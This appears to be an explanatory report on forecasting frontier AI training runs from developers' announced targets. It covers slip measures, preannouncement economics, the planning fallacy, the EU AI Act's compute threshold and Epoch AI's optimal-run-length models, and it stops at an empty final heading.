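# Forecasting frontier AI training runs from developers' announced targets

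## What a training run involves and what developers announce about it

A training run is the computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model, from the first update of its weights to the last. The weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the largest models have trillions of them. A frontier model is one of the most capable, or most expensive to train, at its time. The companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, often announce targets for how large a coming model will be, what it will be able to do, or when it will be available. Investors, regulators and rival companies plan around these targets, so it matters how often developers meet them. This is hard to check because a frontier model is developed over many months, and its developer could reasonably call it finished at several points.

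### How a frontier model comes about

A training run first needs electricity and specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. A developer either builds a data centre or rents capacity in someone else's. According to *AI data centers*, a survey that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and building permits, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power about every ten months. A company that promises a model far larger than its last may therefore be relying on a data centre that has not been built yet.

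While the chips arrive, staff collect text, images and recordings, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form that a model can learn from. Researchers also train small models to find out which designs and data mixtures work, in trials commonly called "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI. Together with other research, these trials cost far more than the run they prepare for. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' research spending on computing went on the final runs for their released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but all three companies spent most of the money on work outside the run that an announcement usually describes, such as experiments, artificial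 training data and unreleased models. Software work can also cause delays. Musk disclosed in December 2026 that a team had spent six to eight months rewriting xAI's training programs from scratch.

Pretraining is the first stage of the training run. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next; a program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of such examples, the developer has a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular skill at following instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic performed, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI estimated from 38 large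 language models that the training time of frontier systems has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

In the later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as proving a theorem or repairing a program, and a scoring procedure rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. Developers usually combine RL with further training on chosen examples, and together these are called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. This stage is therefore hard to schedule, because its length depends on test results that are not available when the run begins.

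Some of the tests assess a model's dangers rather than its quality. Several developers have added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. The developer then connects the model to a chat window, filters and other tools, and often lets its own staff or a few customers try the result. A model is publicly released when anyone can use it through a website, a paid API or downloaded weights. The stages overlap, and a company may still be training a model that some of its customers already use.

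### The dates a forecast may concern

A forecast about a coming model can concern the start of training, the end of pretraining, the public release, or the day the model reaches a stated ability. Even the start of training is ambiguous, because trial runs are training too. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission counts a model's life from the start of the "large pre-training run", the main run that builds its general abilities, and leaves out the smaller experiments before it. Forecasters can sensibly use the same starting point.

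Developers often describe training as complete when only the base model exists, although they continue to update the weights well after pretraining. On 9 June 2026, Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that xAI's 1.5-trillion-parameter model, V9, had finished training and that the company was aiming for a public release in mid-June. On 28 June, Musk announced that Grok 4.5, which xAI had built on V9, was in private testing at two of his companies, SpaceX and Tesla. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) adds that the model had received extra training on data from a programming assistant and that RL was still improving it. "Finished training" had therefore meant the end of pretraining, and the target date for release had passed.

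A hypothetical example shows how far apart the dates can be. On 1 January a company called Alder announces that its next model "will be finished by 30 June and will beat every rival at programming". Pretraining ends on 20 June, RL and testing last until the autumn, and the public gets the model on 28 October. By then a competitor has released a model that is better at programming, and Alder takes the lead only in February, with an update. Alder is ten days early if the announcement is read as a target for pretraining, about four months late if it is read as a target for public release, and more than seven months late if it is read as a target for leading at programming.

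### Four kinds of announced target

An announced target may name a number of parameters, an amount of compute or spending, an ability, or a date. Grok 5, which xAI has been promising since 2025, has had targets of at least three of these kinds. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gathers them.

When developers announce a model's size, they usually mean its number of parameters. In November 2025 Musk told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. Nobody can work out the training compute or the length of the run from this figure without also knowing how much data the model will be trained on. Developers also often don't make clear whether they are counting every parameter or only those used for any one word, which in many recent designs are a small fraction of the total. And the announced size may end up belonging to a model with a different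 name. In April 2026 Musk said that xAI was training seven models at once at its Colossus 2 data centre, including one with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion, but did not make clear which would become Grok 5.

Targets for compute or spending are easier to check than other targets, because contracts and construction sites leave evidence that outsiders can find. Epoch AI reports, for example, that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. How that money will be divided between experiments, final training runs and serving existing users remains open. A larger budget also doesn't guarantee a larger run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, while its annual spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. The size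 of a data centre is also a poor guide to the size of a run, because some of its capacity may go to other uses. Colossus 2, where xAI is training Grok 5, also supplies computing power to Anthropic, a competitor, under agreements that cover about 325,000 GPUs.

Ability is the vaguest of the four. Musk promised that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure, by a clear margin. He didn't say which measures he meant or who would do the measuring, and the standard changes whenever a rival releases something better. He also gave the model about a 10% chance of achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. A single model's result can't prove that estimate wrong, because a 10% chance of success means failure is expected nine times out of ten. Only a long series of such estimates would show whether the percentages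 were accurate.

The most common omission in an announced date is the event it refers to. "Ready", "done" and "coming" can each refer to the end of pretraining, a private test or public release. The timing can also be loose, since a phrase such as "the first quarter" covers ninety days. At the end of 2025, xAI planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. On 10 November 2026, Musk suggested that Grok 5 might take another two or three months to surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. His estimate was for when the model would reach that level of ability, and it only implied a release date.

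### Slip and slip ratio

Comparing announcements with events requires a measure of lateness. Slip is the time between the announced date and the actual date, and it is negative when the event comes early. The slip ratio is the actual time from statement to event, divided by the time announced. If a developer makes a statement on day *s*, names day *a*, and the event happens on day *t*, then

slip = *t* − *a*

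slip ratio = (*t* − *s*) / (*a* − *s*)

A ratio of 1 means the event came exactly on time, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long as the developer had said. On 1 January, Alder announced a target 180 days away. Suppose Alder makes another announcement on 1 September, when the model is already late, promising a public release on 1 October.

| Event, and the statement it is measured from | Days announced | Days taken | Slip in days | Slip ratio |
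|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining, from 1 January | 180 | 170 | −10 | 0.94 |
| Public release, from 1 January | 180 | 300 | 120 | 1.67 |
| Public release, from 1 September | 30 | 57 | 27 | 1.90 |

The second promise was missed by far fewer days than the first, but it was the worse forecast in proportion to its length. Slip, the number of days late, matters to a customer who has to rearrange a budget. The ratio of actual to promised time is better for comparing promises of different lengths. A two-year plan that finishes 120 days late has a ratio of about 1.16, which most builders would be pleased with. Both measures depend on which announcement they are counted from, so a developer that keeps announcing new dates can look punctual or very late depending on which one a critic picks. A fair record has to fix that choice beforehand.

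A count of delays also has to include models that have not been released. On 7 December 2026, 新智元 wrote that Grok 5 was still not out, more than eight months after the end of the quarter in which xAI had planned to release it. Its final delay is unknown, but will be at least that long. Leaving out such cases would make developers look more punctual than they are, because the longest delays are the most likely to be unfinished when the count is made.

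### Two families of forecasting model

Forecasters can treat an announced target in two ways. A fixed-endpoint model takes the announced date or size as given and works out the rest from it. For example, it can use a release date and a stock of chips to calculate when training should start and how much compute the developer can use before the end. A staged-decision model treats the announcement as the developer's present plan. The developer reviews results at several points, called gates, and can then continue, change the design, delay or stop. The forecast gives a probability to each path, including the one on which the model never appears. Both approaches involve uncertainty about quantities such as the number of chips or the speed of the run, but a staged-decision model must also account for uncertainty about what the developer will decide after seeing the results.

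### Who needs such forecasts

Electricity companies need to know when a data centre will draw its full load, and outside testers need staff free when a model is ready to test. Investors fund plans whose results are years away. Governments have a particular interest because some of their rules apply before a model is finished. The clearest example is in the European Union's AI Act.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act classes models with such capabilities as posing systemic risk, and their developers take on extra duties of testing, reporting and security. One of these is to notify the Commission, which the European Commission's *Article 52*, in the version of the same date, requires within two weeks after the model meets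 the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met", so the duty can depend on a forecast. In its guidelines, the Commission reasons that developers allocate computing power well ahead and can therefore estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the Commission expects notice within two weeks, with the figure in FLOP to two significant digits. If it is below, the developer should keep monitoring its actual and expected use. The guidelines set out how the Commission means to enforce the Act, but they do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

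*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine models before release, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers thus have to give the Commission compute estimates privately, under threat of a penalty, for models they may describe much more loosely in public. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class, subject to trade secrets, but does not provide for publishing the estimates.

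How much the notices reveal also depends on where the threshold lies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would pass it within months. He added that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to change it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July.

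## Why developers announce targets, and how well announced dates hold in other industries

No rule like the European Union's duty of notification requires developers to tell the public how large a coming model will be or when it will appear. Developers volunteer most of the targets that forecasters use, because an announcement can help them even if the date proves wrong. Companies in other industries do the same, and researchers have measured how often they meet their dates.

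### What an announcement does for the company that makes it

Investors are an important audience for announced targets, because frontier developers spend heavily long before they earn the money back. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the AI business that the company acquired with xAI took in $3.2 billion in 2025 and made capital investments of $12.7 billion. Such a company needs people to believe in models that do not exist yet. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reported that SpaceX was presenting itself to investors as an AI company, and that AI made up 93% of the market it hoped to sell to. Big targets probably also help with hiring, since many researchers want to work on the largest models.

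In marketing research, a preannouncement is a deliberate statement about a product made well before its launch. Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) describe it as a signal to customers, competitors, distributors and investors. Customers who hear it may delay buying a competitor's product. Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan (2004), in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?*, give the example of IBM, whose announcement of a coming disk-drive system flattened the sales of the market leader, EMC. They also cite an earlier finding that companies made about a quarter of preannouncements in response to a competitor's announcement or launch.

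Announcing a product early can hurt sales of the current one. Osborne Computer told customers about its next machine too early, sales of its existing machines collapsed, and the company filed for bankruptcy. AI developers face less of this risk, and so have less reason to avoid early announcements, because most of their customers pay by the month or by use and lose little by using the present model until the next one arrives.

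Suppliers and partners need dates so they can plan. Wu and colleagues note that when an operating system is late, the firms writing programs for it may have to make their budgets last 6 to 18 months longer or give up. A frontier developer has to persuade chipmakers, builders and power companies to reserve capacity for it years ahead, and an ambitious target gives them a reason to do so.

Critics call a product vaporware when its maker announces it and then delivers it very late or never, and they often mean that the maker intended to mislead. Economists have studied when such deception would be profitable. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* considers an established firm that falsely announces a product to discourage a rival from developing the same thing. *Vaporware* (2008) compares how much an announcement reduces rivals' sales with how much it reduces the firm's own. It finds that the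 tactic is profitable only for a firm with a low market share whose next product would be a large improvement, although dominant firms are usually the ones suspected of it.

### Cheap talk and commitment

In economics, cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send and does not bind the sender. A commitment is costly to go back on. Suppose a developer gains *B* from announcing a date, in investment or customers, and loses *C* if it misses that date. If it privately puts the probability of missing the date at *p*, the announcement pays when

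*B* > *p* × *C*

Suppose *B* is 10 and *C* is 20, in any unit of money. A developer with a 30% chance of being late expects to lose 6, which is less than *B*, so it announces a date. A developer with an 80% chance expects to lose 16, so it doesn't. An announced date therefore has a 70% chance of holding. If *C* falls to 5, both developers announce. With equal numbers of each kind, the chance that an announced date holds drops to 45%, even though neither kind has become more likely to be late.

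Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A developer that gives its chip supplier a false date may end up with idle chips or none, so a date given to a supplier deserves more trust than one aimed at rivals. In *Vaporware* (2010), not the 2008 paper of the same name, Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm model how a firm's concern for its reputation lets cheap talk reveal part of the truth about a product's quality. Mukherjee, in *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media*, argues that watchful customers and journalists now penalize firms heavily for false announcements. But the penalty can't be very large for everyone, since Musk has kept offering new dates for Grok 5 after missing earlier ones.

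Investors seem to judge product announcements by their credibility. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, found that investors rewarded announcements that came with evidence and were hard to reverse, and ignored those a company could easily take back. Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied 101 firms that admitted a delay and found that the news cut their market value by 5.25% on average. Singhal later found that delays also reduce profits, according to Georgia Tech's *Profits Crash When Firms Delay Product Launches*.

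A study that Lee co-wrote of 324 delays in 52 industries between 1989 and 1997 found that rivals' shares fell as well, apparently because investors took the delay as bad news about the whole industry. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private when they made most of their announcements, so they had no public share price to fall when a model was late.

Missing a target harms a developer that has staked something on meeting it, for example by signing a contract that lets customers reclaim money if the model is late. AI companies' largest commitments are for compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the money it had on hand. These commitments are good evidence that Anthropic intends to operate on an enormous scale, but they don't oblige it to finish a particular model by a particular day.

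### A casual post and a securities filing

Missing a target could expose a company to legal liability, and the cost depends on where the company stated the target. American securities law covers social media posts. In 2018 Musk and Tesla each agreed to pay $20 million to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case over Musk's posts about taking Tesla private. But an investor who sued for fraud over a missed model date would have to show that the speaker knew the date was false or was reckless about it, and courts usually dismiss general boasts as too vague to rely on.

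The risk is higher in a registration statement, which a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. Once the statement takes effect, buyers can sue the company over an untrue statement of an important fact without proving intent to deceive. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies that already report to the SEC when they attach meaningful warnings to forward-looking statements. The Act excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Companies going public print the warnings anyway, because courts may consider them under an older doctrine. A missed forecast also isn't automatically an untrue statement. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because events prove it wrong, although it can mislead if the company omits important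 facts about its basis.

SpaceX's June 2026 filing is much more guarded about AI models than Musk's public remarks. In its summary, the company expected the training of its next models to scale "toward multiple trillions of parameters", but it gave no date or model name, and almost any very large model would fit that description. Musk, by contrast, had promised 6 trillion parameters for Grok 5. SpaceX did give dates for other products in the same summary. It expected its Starship rocket to begin carrying payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, and expected to start launching computing satellites as early as 2028.

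Anthropic was just as careful about its own share sale. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC, but it set no date and said the step gave it "the option to go public". The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. It contains 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This target is for an ability and is hard to score. Forecasters should trust a dated statement in a prospectus more than the same statement in a post, but they will find few such statements about models.

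### How late preannounced products turn out to be

Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao published a much-cited study of vaporware, *Truth or Consequences*, in 2001. According to Wu and colleagues, it covered 123 important software products announced ahead of their launch between 1985 and 1995, and 47% came out more than three months late. Larger firms had fewer of these long delays. Bayus and colleagues thought the pattern fitted a theory that some firms announce early to keep competitors out. The 47% excludes shorter delays, so the share of products with any delay was probably well above that.

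Wu and colleagues counted shorter delays too. They asked senior marketing managers in computer hardware, software and telecommunications about the latest product each manager's unit had preannounced in the past two years. Of the 1,226 managers who received the survey, 201 replied and 113 had a usable case. Eighty of the 113 products (70.8%) were late, by an average of 9.3 weeks and anywhere from one week to a year. If the on-time products count as zero, the average delay for the whole sample is about 6.6 weeks.

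The survey also asked about the product and the company, which allowed Wu and colleagues to test seven possible predictors of delay.

| Factor | Delays tended to be | Wu and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The announcement responds to a rival or tries to forestall one | Longer | The firm speaks in haste, at an early stage of development |
| The product will replace the firm's own sales | Longer | Managers hesitate to give up a product that still earns well |
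| The product is innovative | Longer | Technical problems are hard to foresee |
| The firm dominates its market | Shorter | It has a reputation to protect and may attract regulators |
| Partners are powerful | Shorter | They can punish a firm that lets them down |
| Departments work well together | Shorter | Marketing staff consult the developers before promising a date |
| Top managers insist on punctuality | Shorter | Staff treat the date as a priority |

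Coordination between departments had the clearest association with delay. The evidence for market dominance and partner power fell just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The result for products that take sales from the firm's existing ones surprised Wu and colleagues. They had expected firms to hurry these products, because customers stop buying the old product while they wait for the new one.

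Only one in six managers replied, and they were reporting on their own companies. The two-year window also made the longest delays almost impossible to capture. Projects that never finish are another problem. Wu and colleagues cite a 1995 survey by the Standish Group, a research firm, in which companies had cancelled more than 30% of 8,000 American software projects. A better-known figure from the same survey is that 84% of projects failed to finish on time, on budget and with every planned feature. It can't be used as a rate of lateness because it combines three kinds of failure.

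### The planning fallacy and reference-class forecasting

Some of these companies may have announced dates they knew they would miss. Wu and colleagues point out that it is very hard to tell an intention to mislead from honest overambition without something like an internal email. People are also late when they have nothing to gain from a false date.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy in 1979. People expect their own task to go smoothly even when they know that similar tasks have usually run late. Kahneman later described how a team he belonged to expected to finish a school textbook in about two years. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that comparable teams had taken seven to ten years and that about 40% had never finished. The team carried on and took eight years.

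In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, a slip ratio of about 1.64, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. When asked how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, they estimated 48.6 days on average, about a week less than they actually took.

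In further experiments, students who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about their plans and hardly ever about past deadlines. The optimism disappeared when the researchers made them connect past experience to the present task. Students who predicted other people's finishing times weren't overly optimistic either, which is encouraging for outsiders who forecast a developer's progress.

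Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher of large projects, turned this insight into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The planner collects finished projects that resemble the new one, measures how far they exceeded their original estimates, and uses those overruns to adjust the new estimate. The less risk the planner will accept, the larger the adjustment. In guidance for the British transport ministry in 2004, Flyvbjerg's team recommended adding 40% to the estimated cost of a rail project to reduce the chance of an overrun to 50%, or 57% to reduce it to 20%.

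Flyvbjerg's data show worse results than the product surveys. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner reported that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects had met both their budget and their schedule. Averages can hide the worst cases. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 computing projects in 2011 and found a fairly modest average cost overrun of 27%, but one project in six had gone about 200% over budget and almost 70% over schedule.

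Flyvbjerg blames part of this record on optimism and part on promoters who knowingly understate costs to win approval. Reference-class forecasting doesn't need to separate the two, because past overruns reflect both. But the people behind the new project must have incentives similar to those behind the past projects, so dates a company gives to impress investors belong in a different class from dates it writes into a contract with penalties.

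### How far these rates carry over to AI

Frontier models are highly innovative, and their developers often make announcements with a competitor in mind. Both factors were associated with longer delays in Wu and colleagues' survey, so there is good reason to expect more late models than early ones. It is much harder to estimate from other industries how late they will be.

Rates from the product surveys may exaggerate how often a named AI model will miss its release date, because an AI developer can choose which model gets the announced name. If the large model isn't ready, the developer can release a smaller one under that name on the promised date. A maker of disk drives would struggle to do this, because customers can check the capacity. The survey rates are almost no help in predicting whether the model will have the announced size.

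Development cycles are also short. SpaceX counts four major versions of Grok in the two and a half years after November 2023. A 9.3-week delay gives a slip ratio of about 1.7 for a product promised in three months, but only 1.09 for one promised in two years. Wu and colleagues measured lateness only in weeks, so nobody can convert their average into a ratio and apply it to AI.

Targets that depend on a new data centre are more like Flyvbjerg's large projects, although AI companies can build unusually fast. SpaceX reports that it brought the first part of its Colossus data centre into operation in 122 days and the first part of Colossus 2 in 91, while a new 100-megawatt site typically takes about two years. But a company can build quickly and still miss its announced date if that date was too ambitious.

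For a model already in training, the two product studies suggest starting with a 50% to 75% chance that the announced release date will slip. The starting figure should be higher if the date depends on an unfinished data centre, and in both cases forecasters should allow for a very long delay or a cancellation.

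## The fixed-deadline model of training runs and the tests of it

A forecaster can use surveys of other industries to estimate how likely an announced release date is to slip, but not when training has to start or how long it will last. A forecaster can work out both from the date with a fixed-endpoint model. The best-known one for AI is in Epoch AI's *The longest training run*, where Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) asked how long a developer should train a model that it has to finish by a given day. They concluded that large runs would probably last less than 14 or 15 months, because a longer run would lose out to one that started later with better chips and methods. They corrected their figures in 2022 and 2023 and added a new case in May 2026.

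### Starting early or buying better chips

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and must finish training by a date *T*. It buys the chips on the day it starts training, *S*, and runs them until *T*. The developer gets more running time if it starts earlier, but faster chips for the same money if it waits, because manufacturers keep improving them.

Sevilla and colleagues rate chips by their price-performance, the amount of arithmetic a chip can do in a year for each dollar of its price. They assume that price-performance grows at a steady rate *g*, so that at time *t*, in years, it is

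*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × e^(*gt*)

where *H*₀ is the price-performance at the outset and e is about 2.718. The training compute that the developer gets for each dollar is the price-performance on the day of purchase multiplied by the length of the run:

*F* = *H*(*S*) × (*T* − *S*)

The best start date is the one at which *F* stops rising and begins to fall. Differentiating with respect to *S* and setting the result to zero gives

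*H*(*S*) × [*g*(*T* − *S*) − 1] = 0

and therefore

*T* − *S* = 1/*g*

Considering a single day's delay gives the same answer. The delay makes the chips better by a fraction *g*/365 and shortens the run by one day. If the run is longer than 1/*g* years, the improvement in the chips outweighs the lost day; if it is shorter, the developer should already have started. The formula doesn't include the deadline, so the best length is the same for a model due in 2027 as for one due in 2030.

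Earlier work at Epoch AI found that the price-performance of GPUs doubled every 2.46 years. That makes *g* equal to ln 2 / 2.46, or 0.281, which is growth of about 32% a year. The best length is then 1/0.281, or about 3.6 years.

In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and three colleagues at the University of Arizona's observatory had reached the same rule, half in jest, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, which makes 1/*g* about 26 months. They fixed the amount of work instead of the deadline and looked for the earliest finish. A calculation that would take 41.2 months on current machines ends 3.25 months sooner if the researcher waits a year, then buys a new computer and runs it for 26 months. But a calculation that would take less than 26 months finishes earliest if it starts at once. Waiting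 before a short training run, such as one of three months, therefore makes sense only if the developer has a deadline, not if it wants a model of a certain size as soon as possible.

The formula also implies that a badly timed start reduces compute per dollar only modestly. A run that lasts *x* times the best length gets *x* × e^(1 − *x*) of the maximum compute per dollar, which is 82% at half the best length and 74% at twice the best length.

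### Growing budgets, better algorithms and new chips

The 3.6-year figure is based on improvements in chips alone. But developers' budgets have grown much faster than price-performance, so a developer that waits may also have more money to spend. Epoch AI had estimated that the compute in large training runs doubled every 6.3 months, a growth rate of 1.31 a year. Sevilla and colleagues subtracted the 0.281 due to better hardware and attributed the remaining 1.03 to budgets. With both rates included, the best length for a run is 1/1.31 years, or 9.1 months.

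The budget rate, which amounts to multiplying spending by 2.8 each year, has held up well. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. However, those figures cover all of the companies' compute spending, and final training runs are a small part of it.

Researchers also improve algorithms, so the same result takes less compute. Sevilla and colleagues used Hernandez and Brown's measurement of a 44-fold improvement over seven years, a rate of 0.541 per year. Adding hardware improvement brings the rate to 0.822 and makes the best length for a training run 1.2 years, which is the source of the "14–15 months" in Epoch AI's summary. Adding budget growth as well brings the rate to 1.85 and the best length to 6.5 months. The first version of the article gave about 2.5 months for this last case, until a reader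 noticed a mistake in 2023. Hernandez and Brown's data came from image recognition, and Sevilla and colleagues call the rate of algorithmic progress the biggest uncertainty in their model.

So far the developer has used the same chips from start to finish. In practice it can save a half-trained model, add or replace machines, and carry on. Suppose it spends its whole budget on the first day and then buys the best available chips whenever more money comes in. If *I*(*t*) is its total budget by time *t* and *I*′(*t*) is the rate at which new money arrives, its compute by the deadline is

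*H*(*S*) × *I*(*S*) × (*T* − *S*) + ∫ *H*(*u*) × *I*′(*u*) × (*T* − *u*) d*u*, taken from *S* to *T*

The first term is the work done by the original chips. The second adds up the work done by the chips the developer buys on each later day *u*, which run for the time that remains. The best length is again 1/*g*, or 3.6 years. The developer has no reason to wait for a bigger budget, since it can start now and spend the extra money when it comes.

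Better algorithms give it a reason to wait after all, provided that it has to settle on its methods at the start. Sebastian DeLorenzo worked out this case, which Epoch AI added in May 2026. The calculation multiplies all the compute in the formula above by the quality of the algorithms on day *S*. If *b* is the growth rate of budgets and *q* that of algorithms, the best length *L* satisfies

(1 + *q*/(*b* + *g*)) × *gL* + (*qb*/(*b* + *g*)²) × (e^((*b* + *g*)*L*) − 1) = 1

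Nobody can rearrange this to give *L* directly, but a computer finds the answer easily. With the 2022 rates it is 10.2 months.

| What improves | Chips during the run | Growth rates per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Same | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budgets | Developer adds new ones | 0.281 and 1.03 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | Same | 0.281 and 0.541 | 1.2 years |
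| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | Developer adds new ones | 0.281, 1.03 and 0.541 | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and budgets | Same | 0.281 and 1.03 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | Same | 0.281, 1.03 and 0.541 | 6.5 months |

Sevilla and colleagues present these lengths as upper limits and expect real runs to be shorter. A developer that wants its model out quickly, or that can't be sure how fast chips and budgets will grow, has reason not to commit its money to one long run. Machine failures also interrupt training, and they kept Meta from training its OPT model for more than a day or two at a stretch on a cluster of 128 machines. Under the model, a developer that rents its chips should wait until shortly before the deadline and then rent a huge number of them for a short time. Sevilla and colleagues do not study renting in much depth, but they expect the model not to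 apply to a developer that rents a small fraction of the available capacity.

### From a release date back to a start date

To use the fixed-deadline model, a forecaster counts backwards from the announced date. Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical company, promises a public release on 1 December 2027. *T* is the date training ends, so the forecaster first subtracts time for testing the AI model and building the product around it. Allowing two months for this puts *T* at 1 October 2027.

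| Version of the model | Best length | Implied start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and algorithms | 14.6 months | Mid-July 2026 |
| Hardware, budgets and algorithms, same chips | 6.5 months | Mid-March 2027 |

If Alder makes its promise on 1 January 2027, the first version implies that it has already been training for more than five months, and the second that it will start in about ten weeks. That eight-month range is too wide to be much use to an electricity company. Because the lengths are upper limits, each date is better read as the earliest sensible start than as the most likely one. The two-month allowance is also a guess, and any error in it moves the start date by the same amount.

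### The 2025 estimate of the longest run

In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation with newer growth rates. Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, used the version with hardware and algorithms. They took price-performance to be growing by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, so the best length in months is

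12 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 8.6

Their 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because algorithmic progress could plausibly be anything from twofold to sixfold a year.

They then asked when real runs would get that long if training times kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year. That rate came from 38 models, each among the five largest by training compute when it was released. They drew thousands of plausible trends and limits at random and calculated when each trend would reach its limit. The median date was May 2027, and 90% of the dates fell between August 2025 and September 2029. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If runs stop getting longer, compute will therefore grow more slowly unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

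Emberson and Edelman left budgets out because they thought a developer could add newly bought chips during a run, with some engineering effort. A year later, Epoch AI added a case in which the developer can add chips but has to keep the algorithms it started with. Growing budgets still shorten the best run in this case, because more of the compute arrives late, when those algorithms are out of date. With the 2025 rates for hardware and algorithms and the old rate for budgets, the 2026 equation gives a best run of about 6.6 months instead of 8.6.

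The estimate of algorithmic progress matters even more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability and estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level was falling. Their central estimate was sixfold a year, which cuts the best training length to 5.7 months. Training times growing at 1.4 times a year would have reached that limit in early 2026. But their estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending on which family of models they used to estimate the effect of extra compute on ability. The formula gives 40 months for no improvement and just under three months for fiftyfold.

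Developers' spending has also kept rising. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimated that frontier training compute was growing fivefold a year. With the growth from longer runs removed and threefold progress in algorithms added, a developer that keeps the same chips throughout a run should train for about five months.

It isn't clear that the largest runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI has published training times for individual models up to July 2025, and six of those models used more than 10^25 FLOP.

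| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
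| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |

Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but took slightly less time to train. Much of the growth in training time since 2020 seems to have come before GPT-4, because GPT-3 took only 15 days. The sample is only six models, and developers rarely disclose training times. Still, a forecaster who assumed in 2023 that frontier runs would lengthen by 40% a year would have expected Grok 3 to train for about six months, twice the actual time.

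### Why labs might look as if they planned to a deadline

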